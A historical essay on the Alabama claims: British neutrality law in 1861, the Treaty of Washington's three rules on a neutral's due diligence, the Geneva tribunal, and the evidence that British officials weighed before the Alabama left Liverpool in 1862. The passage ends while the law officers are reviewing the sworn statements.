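# The Alabama claims arbitration and a neutral state's duty to police private shipbuilders

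## Neutral states, private shipbuilders and British law in 1861

The Alabama claims were demands for compensation that the United States made on Great Britain after the American Civil War (1861–1865). During the war the Confederacy, the government of the seceding southern states, acquired several warships in Britain, which was neutral. Those ships captured and burned American merchant vessels, and the dispute took its name from the most destructive of them, the Alabama. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871 the two governments agreed to submit the claims to arbitration. The tribunal met in Geneva, and in 1872 it found that Britain had failed in its duty over three of the ships and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

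Private firms built or sold these vessels to customers who did not always state their real purpose, and no British official had ordered, armed or commanded any of them. The dispute was therefore about how much a neutral government must do to stop people on its own soil from supplying one side of a foreign war with warships.

### Why the Confederacy went to Liverpool

Fighting began in April 1861, and within days President Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of the southern coast. The Confederacy had almost no means of challenging it at sea. Mountague Bernard, in *A Historical Account of the Neutrality of Great Britain*, judged that the Confederacy could not build a large sea-going steamer. Bernard was professor of international law at Oxford when he published the book in 1870, and he later helped to prepare the British case at Geneva, so the book is more useful for its facts than for its judgments.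 His account of southern industry relied on Raphael Semmes, the Confederate officer who went on to command the Alabama. Semmes recalled that the whole Confederacy could not produce a complete steam engine of any size. Some of its vessels had engines too weak to drive them faster than five miles an hour, and the navy burned many fine ships just before completion because Union troops were approaching the yards.

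The cruise of the Sumter showed how much damage a few better ships might do to American trade. Semmes spent two months at New Orleans converting the steamer into a commerce raider, a warship that hunts the enemy's merchant ships. It ran past the blockade on 30 June 1861, cruised for six months and took seventeen prizes. Bernard thought it neither stout nor speedy. Even so, by the end of the year insurance rates on American shipping had risen by four or five per cent, and shippers had started to disguise their cargoes as neutral property.

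By the winter of 1861–62 the Confederate government had sent two officers to Europe to buy several steamers or have them built. The more important, James Bulloch, was a Georgian who had served in the United States Navy and then in the mail steamers. He settled near Liverpool and dealt with private yards there as any foreign customer might. His superiors had told him to be cautious. Bernard thought this was probably because they knew England had a neutrality law similar to the American one. The orders looked like normal work to the builders. Laird Brothers, which built the Alabama, later said it had supplied warships to the British government, foreign governments and their agents for more than thirty years.

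American consuls reported suspicious ships to Charles Francis Adams, the United States minister in London, who took the serious cases to the foreign secretary, Lord Russell. In August 1861 Adams complained about the Bermuda, a steamer at Hartlepool that he believed was being fitted out for the Confederacy. She turned out to be a blockade-runner, a merchant ship meant to slip cargo past the Union squadrons. Blockade-runners could look much like future raiders while in port, but Britain had no duty to stop them.

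### The proclamation of 13 May 1861

A neutral state is one that stays at peace with both sides of a war and owes impartiality to each. On land this mostly means keeping out of the war. At sea the war also affected the neutral's merchants, because international law gave each belligerent (a party to the war) the right to stop neutral ships, search them, and seize those that ran a blockade or carried contraband (goods of military use). The neutral accepted this in return for being left in peace. Bernard stressed that these rights and duties are inseparable, so a state that concedes any right of war to one side must concede the same rights to the other or become the first side's ally.

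Britain had strong reasons to settle its position early. By Bernard's figures, Britain and its colonies accounted for more than three-fifths of United States foreign trade, and Britain drew much of its imported food from the American West and the raw cotton for its largest manufacturing industry from the South. On 13 May 1861 the Queen issued a proclamation, reprinted in The Spectator's *The Neutrality Proclamation*, that declared "a strict and impartial neutrality" between the government of the United States and "certain States styling themselves the Confederate States of America". She warned British subjects against enlisting on either side, fitting out or arming ships for either, breaking a lawful blockade, or carrying contraband. Anyone who did these things would do so at their own peril and without the Crown's protection.

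Britain's proclamation of neutrality made the Confederacy a belligerent by treating the two sides as "contending parties" in a war, although it did not use the word "belligerent". Recognition as a belligerent falls well short of recognition as an independent state. It meant that British ports and courts would treat the Confederate flag, the commissions of Confederate naval officers and the rulings of Confederate prize courts (the courts that decide whether a captured ship was lawful prey) as they would treat those of any state at war. Britain therefore regarded Confederate raiders as warships and did not regard their crews as pirates. Recognition also meant that Britain owed both sides the duties of a neutral.

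Washington resented the Queen's declaration of neutrality as a hasty favour to rebels. Britain had a precedent from the 1820s, when the Greeks rose against Turkey. The foreign secretary, George Canning, told the Turkish government that a community which sends armed ships to sea must be treated as either a belligerent or a pirate (Arielli, Frei and Van Hulle, 2016, *The Foreign Enlistment Act, International Law, and British Politics, 1819–2014*). Later, in the Prize Cases, which came before the US Supreme Court in its December term of 1862, all nine judges agreed that Lincoln could lawfully blockade the South only if a war existed. Five held that war had existed in April 1861 and that this had made foreign powers neutral. Four thought that war in the legal sense began only when Congress recognised it on 13 July. On the majority's view, the Queen had declared neutrality in a war already under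 way, so the complaint of haste loses most of its legal force.

### Selling guns and launching an expedition

Under the accepted practice of the time, a neutral government such as Britain's could let its merchants sell arms to both sides, and a belligerent harmed by the trade had to catch the cargo at sea. Exports of arms and munitions from Britain to the United States rose from £45,076 in 1860 to £999,197 in 1862, nearly all of it for the North. Over the same period, exports to the British West Indies, where blockade-runners picked up goods for the South, rose from £6,050 to £367,578. The United States government complained about the West Indies trade, but President Franklin Pierce had defended the same kind of trade in 1854, during the Crimean War, when American citizens were selling gunpowder and arms to all buyers.

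A neutral could not, however, let either side launch a hostile expedition from its territory. Bernard gave two reasons for treating expeditions differently from arms sales. An expedition injures the other belligerent directly, because it leaves harbour ready to fight. A government can also usually prevent one with ordinary police measures, whereas supervising every sale of rifles would constantly interfere with commerce. In his account, an expedition by sea requires a ship capable of war, an armament, and a present intention to use them for war. Until someone brings these together, the ship and armament are only articles of trade.

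American lawyers drew the line at an earlier stage. Richard Henry Dana, who edited the standard American treatise on international law, wrote that "the intent covers all cases, and furnishes the test". On this view, if people in a neutral country build a hull or cast guns as part of a plan to send out a cruiser, it does not matter where the hull and guns are put together.

Bernard argued that that rule was impractical. Almost any fast, solid ship could capture unarmed merchant ships after a little carpentry, and several Confederate raiders had begun as merchant vessels, so a government would have to answer for every steamer that somebody suspected. He also asked whether Britain would have wronged the Confederacy if the Union navy had bought a light vessel at Halifax, in British North America, and guns for her in another British port. These objections are fair for an ordinary steamer, but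 they are weaker for a vessel designed as a warship and ordered for a man whom the government has good reason to think is a Confederate officer, because officials then do not have to guess the ship's purpose from details such as the width of her hatches.

### Section 7 of the Foreign Enlistment Act

In 1861, British officials could act against a shipbuilder only under the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819, whatever Britain owed the United States. Parliament had passed the Act because British volunteers, well over 5,000 of them in the 1810s, were setting out to fight for Spain's rebelling American colonies. Spain protested, and the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, asked the law officers (the government's senior legal advisers) whether he could stop them. They replied that the older statutes covered service under foreign princes, states or potentates, which did not include unrecognised rebels,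 and suggested copying the American Neutrality Act of 1794. The new Act therefore covered service for any "persons exercising or assuming to exercise" the powers of government. Forty years later, that wording covered the Confederacy regardless of its legal status.

Sir James Mackintosh, who led the Act's opponents in the House of Commons, argued that it favoured Spain and that international law did not oblige Britain to change its domestic law. Sir William Scott, the leading British judge of wartime captures at sea, answered that strict neutrality meant giving neither side any help, and that domestic legislation was the best way to enforce it. Arielli and colleagues found that the Act did not deter volunteers from travelling to Spanish America.

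Section 7 made it an offence for anyone in the United Kingdom or the British dominions, without a royal licence, to "equip, furnish, fit out, or arm" a vessel, to attempt or procure this, or to knowingly help in it. The person had to intend the ship for the service of a foreign state or of people claiming to govern one, either as a transport or store ship or to "cruise or commit hostilities" against a government or people with whom Britain was at peace. A court could punish the offender with a fine, imprisonment or both. The ship was forfeit to the Crown, along with all the arms and stores that belonged to her or were on board.

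Customs and excise officers could seize a ship, as could naval officers who already had authority to make seizures under the revenue and navigation laws. The Crown then had to prosecute the ship in the courts that dealt with smuggling. The Foreign Office sent Adams's warnings to the Treasury, which sent them to the commissioners of customs, who sent them to the collector at the port. The collector's report came back by the same route. Ministers also wanted the law officers' opinion before a seizure, and the yard kept working in the meantime.

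The statute was difficult to enforce for three reasons. First, it did not use the verb "build", and lawyers disagreed about whether a hull without guns could count as "equipped" or "fitted out". Second, even if everyone believed that a ship was for the Confederacy, a court would want witnesses or papers to prove intent, and the people who knew most had the least reason to talk. Third, officers who seized a ship wrongly risked a claim for damages. They could seize a ship that was already forfeit because of an offence, but section 7 gave them no separate power to hold one on suspicion while they made inquiries. The section also had no provision on damages if the court released the ship, so the owner could rely on the general remedies for wrongful seizure, and the claim could be large for an idle steamer with a delivery date. It is hard to judge from the text of the Act how much this risk worried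 officials in 1861, but it gave a cautious collector a reason to wait for better evidence.

### How a builder could stay inside the law

A ship built in Britain could become a Confederate warship without ever being armed in a British harbour. Suppose a Confederate agent orders a fast steamer from a yard on the Mersey, with a strong deck, a magazine and openings for guns, but no guns. After the last payment, she leaves with coal and ordinary stores, her papers made out for a Mediterranean port. In the same month, a merchant ship loads cannon and powder, a common and lawful cargo, at another British port. The two ships meet off an island outside British waters, where the crews move the guns to the steamer and an officer reads out his Confederate commission, and she becomes a warship. The Alabama was armed in much this way at the Azores.

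Under the narrow reading of section 7, nobody in Britain has broken the law, because neither the yard that built the ship nor the merchant who sold the guns equipped a vessel for war. George Mellish, a leading barrister, gave that opinion on the Alabama in February 1863. He said that building a ship suited to war and delivering her to a buyer known or suspected to be a belligerent's agent was no offence unless the builder took part in equipping her for war. Two other counsel, H. M. Cairns and James Kemplay, agreed that April and added that the answer would be the same if Lairds had known they were building for a Confederate agent. Lairds said they had not known of the purchaser's plans to arm and man the ship abroad.

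The law officers read the Act more widely and thought an unarmed warship liable to seizure, but the customs department's legal advisers told it that it had neither the duty nor the power to seize one. When the question reached the judges in the case of another ship, an English court split equally and a Scottish court adopted the wider reading, according to a paper printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. Bulloch's scheme took advantage of that doubt, which Parliament removed only with a new Act in 1870. The Americans had suggested a remedy as early as 7 September 1861, when the secretary of state, William Seward, told Adams to remind Russell of a law that Congress had passed in 1838 to keep American citizens out of a rebellion in Canada. In the instruction, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of correspondence and documents*, Seward says that the law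 "effectually prevented" intervention. He was arguing the American case, but the instruction shows that Britain had notice of the weakness in its own statute before the Alabama sailed.

### What one state owes another for private acts

A shipbuilder who broke the Foreign Enlistment Act wronged the Crown, and the Crown could prosecute. Whether Britain had wronged the United States was a separate question that a gap in a British statute could not settle. The rules of state responsibility determine when a state has broken international law and what it then owes the injured state. The first step is usually attribution, which means treating an act as the state's own, as when a customs officer or a naval captain acts in an official capacity. Laird Brothers were not officials, so their work could not be attributed to Britain, but a state can still be liable for its own failure to prevent what private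 people do. The American case alleged such a failure. According to the outline reproduced by Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal texts, its first ground was that "want of due diligence" by the British government had let ships fit out in British ports and then leave to make war on the United States.

Due diligence is the care a state must take to prevent harm by people it does not control. It depends on the state's effort as well as the result, so a ship may escape without a breach if the government did what it reasonably could. Both sides at Geneva accepted that such a duty existed but disagreed about how much it required. One argument printed in The Gazette was that none of the three rules on neutral duties in the Treaty of Washington required a government to prevent the forbidden acts in all circumstances. The arbitrators held, in the award as The Gazette printed it, that a neutral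 must show care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for a belligerent. Bernard, writing before the treaty, had accepted that neglecting ordinary police measures without reasonable excuse gave the injured state a just complaint. He thought it oppressive to demand compensation from a neutral too weak to resist overwhelming force, though he added that a state pleading such weakness may forfeit the ordinary rights of a neutral. Britain could hardly make that plea, since it had the largest navy in the world.

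There was no permanent court in which the United States could have sued Britain. It could negotiate, threaten, fight or persuade Britain to accept arbitration. In an arbitration between states, the parties agree by treaty on the judges, the question and often the law to be applied, and they promise in advance to carry out the decision. The arbitrators have only the powers that the treaty gives them, so the wording of the Treaty of Washington mattered greatly to both governments.

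## The Treaty of Washington and its three rules

Adams, the American minister in London, began claiming compensation for the Alabama's captures while she was still at sea. According to a Library of Congress account, arbitration first came up in 1863, without result. Lord Russell explained Britain's refusal in August 1865, four months after the main Confederate army surrendered. He said an arbitrator would have to decide whether the British government had used due diligence, which he equated with good faith, and whether the law officers had correctly understood the Foreign Enlistment Act. He thought the Crown could not put either question to a foreign government without losing its dignity. Lord Stanley, who became foreign secretary in 1866, was willing to arbitrate over the ships. The talks stalled when he refused Seward's demand that the arbitrator also consider Britain's recognition of the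 Confederacy.

In January 1869 the next American minister, Reverdy Johnson, signed a convention with Stanley's successor, Lord Clarendon. The Johnson-Clarendon Convention would have sent all unsettled claims by citizens of either country since 1853 to a commission of four. It contained no expression of regret and no statement of a neutral's duties. The Senate rejected it on 13 April 1869 by 54 votes to 1.

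Charles Sumner of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, made the main speech against the convention. He argued that Britain had injured the nation and that settling private debts would not make up for it. He put the ships and cargoes destroyed at about $15 million and the wider loss to American merchant shipping at $110 million. He also argued that British help had prolonged the war, perhaps doubling its length, and that Britain should answer for the added cost. The Union had spent more than $4 billion on the war. These wider losses later became the indirect claims, which nearly wrecked the arbitration in 1872. No British ministry could agree to arbitrate claims that large, and for more than a year neither side found a way to settle the dispute.

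Events in Europe then gave Britain its own reason to settle. France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, and that autumn Russia renounced the clauses of the 1856 peace treaty that kept its warships out of the Black Sea. A war between Britain and Russia seemed possible. Britain owned the world's largest merchant fleet, and American yards could have supplied Russia with cruisers just as Liverpool had supplied the Confederacy. The United States could then have defended itself with Britain's own wartime arguments. In 1866 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to loosen the American neutrality law, although the Senate did not adopt it. Britain therefore had much to gain from a rule that would bind the United States in future, even if it had to accept a judgment on its own past conduct.

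Sir John Rose sounded out the American government early in 1871. On 26 January the British minister in Washington formally proposed a joint commission on a boundary dispute, and the Americans agreed on condition that it also take up the Civil War claims. Each government appointed five commissioners. Hamilton Fish, the secretary of state, led the American side, and Earl de Grey and Ripon led the British side, which included Bernard. The commissioners signed the treaty on 8 May 1871. Caleb Cushing, one of the American counsel at Geneva, wrote in *The Treaty of Washington* (1873) that the treaty's forty-three articles disposed of five separate controversies.

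Trans-Lex's *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)* reproduces Article I, in which the British government expresses regret "for the escape, under whatever circumstances, of the Alabama and other vessels". With the phrase "under whatever circumstances", Britain avoided admitting fault, and in the same article it declined to admit the claims. Still, the Johnson-Clarendon Convention put before the Senate had contained no expression of regret.

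### Preparing a ship and letting her leave

Article VI required the arbitrators to apply three rules, together with any principles of international law that were "not inconsistent therewith", so general international law could fill gaps in the rules but could not override them.

The first rule required a neutral government to use due diligence in two ways. It had to try to prevent the "fitting out, arming, or equipping" in its territory of any ship it had "reasonable ground to believe" was intended for war against a friendly state. It also had to use "like diligence" to prevent the departure of any ship intended for such a war that had been "specially adapted" to warlike use, "in whole or in part", within its jurisdiction.

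The duty to prevent fitting out concerns work in the yard or the harbour. Its verbs resemble those of section 7 of the Foreign Enlistment Act, which also omits "build". If the rule had stopped there, Britain could have argued, as counsel had advised in 1863, that nobody had armed or equipped a warship that left without guns. The duty to prevent departure made that argument much less useful. A builder who gives a steamer a strengthened deck, a magazine and openings for guns has specially adapted her at least in part. The government must then try to keep her in port, even if her guns are travelling in another ship.

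The words "specially adapted" also limit the duty. Under the first rule, a government need not stop an ordinary merchant steamer from leaving, even if a belligerent plans to convert her abroad, unless she has been altered for war in that government's territory. This partly answers Bernard's objection that a neutral would be responsible for every fast steamer under suspicion.

The phrase "reasonable ground to believe" sets the level of suspicion at which the duty begins. This is lower than the proof of intent the Crown needed in court to convict a shipbuilder or forfeit a ship. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the duty applied even if ministers were not persuaded themselves, provided they held evidence, such as sworn statements, that would have persuaded a sensible official.

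However, the words appear only in the part of the rule about fitting out. The part about departure refers to a vessel intended for war "as above", and the third rule does not mention belief. The Gazette printed an argument, apparently by British counsel, that the condition is express in the first rule and implied in the third. That seems right, because officials cannot try to stop a plan they have no hint of.

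British counsel also wanted the arbitrators to judge both diligence and belief by the means of prevention with which the neutral "is, or ought to be, provided". By including "ought to be", counsel conceded a lot, since a government that ought to have had a stronger statute cannot easily defend itself by pointing to a weak one. They tried to limit the concession by arguing that where the duty rested on a government's undertaking to enforce its own legislation in good faith, that legislation set the standard of diligence. The tribunal later refused to accept the weakness of British law as an excuse.

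The American reply, also printed in The Gazette, objected to interpreting the rules through the general propositions of legal writers. It argued that the two governments had written the rules to settle doubts about particular past events, so the arbitrators should look to that dispute for their meaning. The copy held by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that the Americans had argued about Britain's means and the meaning of due diligence under separate headings. They could therefore claim that Britain had the power to act, however due diligence was defined.

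### Ports, supplies and persons

The second rule required a neutral not to "permit or suffer" either belligerent to use the neutral's ports or waters as a "base of naval operations" against the other, or to use them to renew or increase its military supplies or arms or to recruit men.

A base of naval operations is a place from which a warship draws what it needs to keep fighting. This was hard to apply because neutral ports regularly admitted warships of both sides for repairs, food and coal. In January 1862 Britain had limited a belligerent warship to enough coal to reach the nearest port of its own country, and barred it from coaling again in British waters for three months without special permission. A raider that kept to those limits could still cruise for a long time by moving from one colony to the next. The arbitrators decided, in the text given by Dipublico's *The Geneva Award in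 the "Alabama" Claims*, that coal supplies broke the rule only when they were connected with "special circumstances of time, of persons, or of place", so a single load was not enough to turn a harbour into a base.

The treaty's wording on military supplies worried the British government within weeks of the signing. A broad reading might forbid a neutral to let its merchants export arms, a trade from which the Union had bought far more than the South. In June 1871 the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, raised the rule's meaning with the American minister, Robert Schenck, who had been one of the commissioners. Britain wanted the prohibition to cover only the supplying of warships, not ordinary commerce. The question did not affect the arbitration, because Article I sent only claims arising from the acts of particular vessels to the tribunal.

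The second rule does not mention diligence, so on its own it could be read as a guarantee, although "permit or suffer" suggests that the government must have known of the use or at least tolerated it. The third rule requires due diligence to prevent breaches of the other duties, both in the neutral's harbours and coastal waters and "as to all persons within its jurisdiction".

The third rule covered "all persons within its jurisdiction", including people who had no part in building ships, such as an agent who hired sailors for a raider or a merchant who loaded her guns on a second ship. It applied regardless of nationality, so it covered James Bulloch, the Confederate agent in Liverpool, as well as the British firms he dealt with. It also applied in the British colonies, so a harbour official in the Bahamas or Australia could put Britain in breach. Because the duty stopped at the limits of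 its jurisdiction, Britain did not have to police an anchorage in the Azores, which belonged to Portugal, but it did have to watch people in Britain who arranged for ships to meet there.

### American practice from 1793

The Americans could say that they had accepted similar duties as a neutral. In 1793 France was at war with Britain, and the French minister in the United States, Edmond-Charles Genêt, was arranging for privateers (private ships licensed to capture enemy vessels) to arm in American ports. President Washington proclaimed neutrality in April, but Congress had passed no law to enforce it, so his cabinet wrote rules for the ports. The text at The American Presidency Project bears the names of Thomas Jefferson, Alexander Hamilton, Henry Knox and Edmund Randolph, and Hamilton sent the rules to the customs collectors on 4 August. Under one rule, foreign ships that had not armed in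 American ports could generally enlist their own countrymen there, as long as the men did not live in the United States.

On 5 September Jefferson, the secretary of state, wrote to the British minister, George Hammond, about three British ships that the privateers had taken, the Lovely Lass, the Prince William Henry and the Jane of Dublin. The American statute book prints this letter after the *Explanatory Article* of 1798, a supplement to a later treaty with Britain. Jefferson wrote that treaties with three other belligerents obliged the United States to protect their ships in American waters "by all the means in our power" and to recover any that were taken, but not to pay compensation if it had used all those means and failed. Washington had decided to apply the same standard to Britain, although no treaty required it. He also extended it to ships captured on the high seas and brought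 into American ports by privateers that had armed there.

President Washington's government had deliberately held back from using all its means to return prizes brought in between 5 June and 7 August, so it would pay for any that it could not return. It would use every means to return later prizes, and Jefferson gave no opinion that Britain could claim payment if those means failed. If the government held back again, however, Washington would think compensation equally due. Jefferson asked Hammond to report prizes directly to the state governors, who could not restore a ship they did not know about. He also proposed that the customs collector and the British consul choose people to value each ship and cargo.

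Americans used the letter against Britain during the Civil War. The pamphlet *English Neutrality*, whose subtitle asks whether the Alabama was a British pirate, quoted it along with a passage from Hamilton's works. In that passage, the United States expected the French minister to return prizes taken by privateers fitted out in American ports. If he did not, it promised to indemnify the owners and have France reimburse the cost. The precedent strongly supports the main principle, that a neutral should pay if it could have acted and chose not to. It gives less support on the losses at issue in the Alabama claims, because Jefferson's offer covered prizes that reached an American port, where the government could act on them, and the Alabama burned most of its prizes at sea.

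Britain secured the offer in the Jay Treaty, which was signed in London on 19 November 1794 and came into force in October 1795. The official compilation, *Amity, Commerce, and Navigation (Jay Treaty)*, lists Jefferson's letter as an annex, and Emerson Kent's *Jay Treaty* notes that Article VII mentions the letter. Under that article, a commission with members from both countries heard British claims for prizes taken by privateers armed in American ports, as well as American claims over ships that Britain had seized. So Britain had already been the claimant in an arbitration about a neutral's failure to control its ports.

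Congress meanwhile passed the Neutrality Act of 1794, and then a stronger one when ships from American ports began fighting for the rebels in South America. The Office of the Historian's *Neutrality act of March 3, 1817* required the owners of an armed ship to give a bond before sailing, worth twice the value of ship and cargo, that they would not use her against a friendly state. Customs collectors had to detain a vessel "manifestly built for warlike purposes" if the number of men aboard or other circumstances made a hostile cruise probable, and could hold her until the President decided the matter or the owner gave a bond. British collectors had no comparable power under section 7. In 1818 Congress replaced the two-year 1817 Act with a permanent law that kept the power of detention.

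The 1871 treaty's duty to prevent a ship's departure resembles this American power, because both apply before a court has ruled. But the American power covered only vessels whose cargo consisted mainly of arms and munitions, so a collector might have struggled to apply it to a ship that left port without her guns. The treaty's wording, "fitting out, arming, or equipping", was also wider than that of the main American offence, which was to "fit out and arm" a ship. *Title 67 Neutrality*, a later codification, kept the "and".

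The ban on increasing a warship's force in a neutral port also had a precedent in American law, the 1817 Act, which punished anyone who added to the number or size of a warship's guns. In one early case, described in the notes to GovInfo's copy of the 1794 Act, a French privateer put its guns, masts and sails ashore during repairs and then took them back aboard. The court held that putting back the same equipment did not increase the ship's force. According to another note, a neutral could permit both belligerents to equip warships in its territory without breaching its neutrality. The first rule of 1871 was stricter, since a government that helped both sides equally would still break it.

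The United States had also refused to pay compensation. Portugal complained that privateers from Baltimore were capturing its ships under the flag of South American rebels, and around 1820 it asked for compensation. John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state and the father of Charles Francis Adams, refused, saying that the government had done what the law allowed. Russell cited this case against the younger Adams in 1865. It was a fair reply to the claim that the United States always paid, although Congress had at least strengthened its law when Portugal complained.

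### Britain's reservation

In Article VI, Britain declared that it could not assent to the three rules as principles of international law "in force at the time when the claims mentioned in Article I. arose". To strengthen friendly relations and make "satisfactory provision for the future", it nevertheless agreed that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to act on those principles. Both governments also promised to observe the rules between themselves from then on.

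An argument at Geneva printed in The Gazette, apparently by American counsel, explained the reservation as a protection for Britain's reputation. Without it, a finding against Britain would have meant that it had broken duties it now acknowledged as binding. The reservation let Britain maintain, even after such a finding, that it had obeyed the law as it stood in 1862. It made no difference to who should pay.

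Because the treaty supplied the rules, the arbitrators did not have to decide whether customary law in 1862 required a neutral to stop an unarmed warship. This weakens the award as precedent, since a state that has not agreed to the rules can argue that Britain lost under a standard it accepted nine years after the event. The United States maintained that the rules only wrote down existing law. The practice of 1793 supports this for privateers that armed in port, but it supports a duty to detain a ship without guns much less strongly.

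Other parts of the award depend less on the treaty. The tribunal held that a warship's immunity in foreign ports rests on courtesy between nations and is not an absolute right, so it could not protect a ship created by a breach of neutrality. In Dipublico's text of the award, the arbitrators present this as a point about the law of nations. Britain's reservation concerned only the three rules, so a later court could follow or reject this reasoning on its merits.

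The two governments also promised to bring the rules to the attention of other maritime powers and invite those powers to accept them. This would have given Britain what it wanted most, a limit on foreign shipyards in its next war. They never sent the invitation. The two governments discussed a joint note but disagreed about its wording and about how to explain the second rule. After the award, British politicians also objected to some of the arbitrators' interpretations and did not want to recommend the rules on those terms. The rules remained an agreement between the two countries until the Hague Convention of 1907 adopted much of their content.

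### The tribunal at Geneva

Under Article I, the President of the United States, Queen Victoria, the King of Italy, the President of the Swiss Confederation and the Emperor of Brazil each named one arbitrator. If any of the last three failed to do so within two months, the King of Sweden and Norway would choose instead. A majority of the five arbitrators would decide every question, so neither the American nor the British government could block a result through its own appointee.

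The American arbitrator was Charles Francis Adams, who had sent Russell many of the warnings that the American case now depended on. Britain chose Sir Alexander Cockburn, the Lord Chief Justice of England. Count Frederick Sclopis, an Italian jurist, presided. Switzerland appointed Jakob Stämpfli, a former president of the Confederation, and Brazil appointed the Viscount of Itajubá, its minister in France (award preamble, Trans-Lex). Adams was not detached from the facts, but three of the arbitrators came from outside the dispute, so his vote could not settle any issue alone.

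According to the Library of Congress account, Geneva was chosen because Switzerland was neutral during the fighting in Europe and the city had good international communications. The arbitrators sat in the city hall, in the room where governments had concluded the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

Most of the procedure was in writing. Each government had six months from the exchange of ratifications on 17 June 1871 to deliver its case, and the tribunal met on 15 December to receive both. The treaty then gave the parties four months for counter-cases and new evidence, and two more for written arguments. If a government referred to a document that only it possessed, the other could demand a copy, which was useful to the Americans because the papers showing what British officials had known were in London. Lawyers could speak only if the arbitrators asked for more on a point, and the other side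 then had a right to reply. The tribunal reassembled on 15 June 1872, and lawyers later argued about due diligence, the treatment of cruisers that returned to British ports, and the cruisers' supplies.

Article VII required the tribunal to determine "as to each vessel separately" whether Britain had failed in any duty, by act or omission, before considering damages. Both governments therefore had to set out, ship by ship, what British officials had learned, when they had learned it and what they had done. The arbitrators met in private to consider damages. E. Benjamin Andrews, in the chapter *The Treaty of Washington* of his American history, counted thirty-two conferences before the decision of 14 September.

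## The Alabama and its departure from Liverpool in July 1862

The Alabama was the only cruiser on which all five arbitrators found against Britain. Most of what is known about her departure comes from the British government's files. The State Department's *Statement of facts relative to the Alabama* reprints the part of the British case that dealt with her. The case was a defence, so its argument is one-sided, but it quotes letters, customs reports and sworn statements at length, so readers can follow what officials knew almost day by day.

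### Suspicion without proof

Laird Brothers launched the hull, yard number 290, at Birkenhead, across the Mersey from Liverpool, on 15 May 1862. Thomas Dudley, the American consul at Liverpool, had known about her since he took up his post in November 1861. He wrote to Adams about her before and just after the launch, but Adams did not raise her with Russell until 23 June, when she was nearly finished.

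Adams enclosed a letter in which Dudley reported that two officers from the Sumter, Semmes's first raider, had said in Liverpool that the ship was for the Confederacy. A foreman in Lairds' yard had said the same. The officers of a blockade-runner expected Bulloch to command her. Dudley thought she would carry eleven guns and be ready in nine or ten days.

The note arrived on 24 June, and the next day the Foreign Office sent copies to the law officers and to the Treasury, which passed the note on to the customs commissioners. On 30 June two of the law officers, Sir William Atherton and Sir Roundell Palmer, replied that if Adams had his facts right, the building and equipment of the steamer were "a manifest violation of the foreign-enlistment act". They advised the government to have the customs at Liverpool establish the facts, and to start proceedings as soon as there was enough evidence.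 At this stage, customs officers could lawfully inspect the ship, question the builders and look for witnesses, but they could not force anyone to answer.

The customs commissioners reported on 1 July that their officers could enter the yard at any time and that Lairds had not tried to hide that the ship was a warship. A surveyor confirmed Dudley's description of her except for the type of engine. She had powder canisters on board but no guns. Lairds did not deny that she was for a foreign government but would not discuss her destination. The customs solicitor saw no ground for detaining her, and the commissioners suggested that Dudley take his evidence to the collector at Liverpool.

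A week after Adams's note, the main fact in doubt was which government had ordered the ship. Dudley had already checked whether it was Spain, as Lairds had told visitors in April. He asked the American legation to find out, and the Spanish embassy denied it. The Foreign Office could have asked every foreign legation in London the same question without any special legal power, but nothing in the printed correspondence suggests that it did.

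On 9 July Dudley wrote to the collector, S. Price Edwards, with more detail. He said Bulloch was an officer of the Confederate navy, went on board almost daily and had chosen the cabin furniture. A young passenger from the blockade-runner had said that Fraser, Trenholm & Co., a Liverpool firm that acted for the Confederacy, had provided the money. Dudley would not name most of his informants, who had spoken in confidence. Edwards replied that his officers could not act on such a statement without legal evidence. On 10 July a surveyor named Morgan found no guns on board and no gun platforms fitted, although Dudley had said the platforms were already screwed to the deck.

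F. J. Hamel, the customs solicitor, warned on 11 July that a failed seizure would make the collector liable for damages, and he dismissed most of Dudley's letter as hearsay. He was right that a court would not have accepted such evidence. It is hard to call the refusal to seize the ship at that point unreasonable under the statute.

 

The customs officers' passivity is harder to defend. The law officers had told the government to find out the truth, but the customs officers waited for Dudley to bring them proof. The correspondence records no attempt by customs to find its own witnesses, although a sailor could learn the ship's purpose by applying for a job on her.

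### The sworn evidence

On Monday 21 July Dudley returned to the custom house with his solicitor, A. T. Squarey, and six sworn statements. The strongest came from William Passmore, a seaman who had served in the Royal Navy during the Crimean War and had worked on board the ship for about four weeks. He swore that Matthew Butcher, the captain who was hiring the crew, had told him that the ship was going out to the Confederate government and would fight for it. He also described a magazine, racks for shot, openings for guns and about thirty hands, most of whom had served in fighting ships.

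The other five statements were weaker. One witness had seen Bulloch giving what looked like orders to the workmen on board. Another statement repeated what an apprentice in the yard had told the American vice-consul. Edwards sent all six to London that day, saying that only Passmore's seemed important. He asked for instructions by telegraph because the ship was ready for sea and could leave at any hour. As a customs officer, he could lawfully have seized her on Passmore's oath, at the risk Hamel had described.

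On 22 July the assistant solicitor of customs, J. O'Dowd, advised that a seizure required evidence good enough to support a criminal charge. Hamel agreed, but added that if a court fined someone for enlisting men for foreign service, the customs might lawfully detain the ship until somebody paid the fine or gave bail. He thought the evidence too weak for the customs to prosecute, but said that Dudley could do so at his own risk. The commissioners told Edwards not to act, sent the papers to the Treasury, and suggested consulting the law officers if ministers had any doubt.

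The Foreign Office received the papers on 23 July, marked them "Immediate" and sent them to the law officers. Squarey was in London that day with two more sworn statements for the customs commissioners. Edward Roberts, a ship's carpenter working on board, swore that he had seen Bulloch there five or six times. Robert Taylor, a sailor whom Union forces had captured running the blockade, swore that he had told Butcher he wanted revenge on the Northerners for taking his clothes, and that Butcher had replied that he would soon have the chance.

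Squarey also brought an opinion from Robert Collier, a senior barrister consulted by the Americans. Collier thought it was the collector's duty to detain the ship. If the government did not enforce the Foreign Enlistment Act in this case, he wrote, the Act was "little better than a dead letter". O'Dowd disagreed, but he respected Collier's reputation enough to recommend asking the law officers. The second set of papers went to them the same day. Collier was advising a client, but the law officers reached the same conclusion six days later. They had the same evidence, plus a statement by Henry Redden, the ship's boatswain, which the Foreign Office forwarded on Saturday 26 July.

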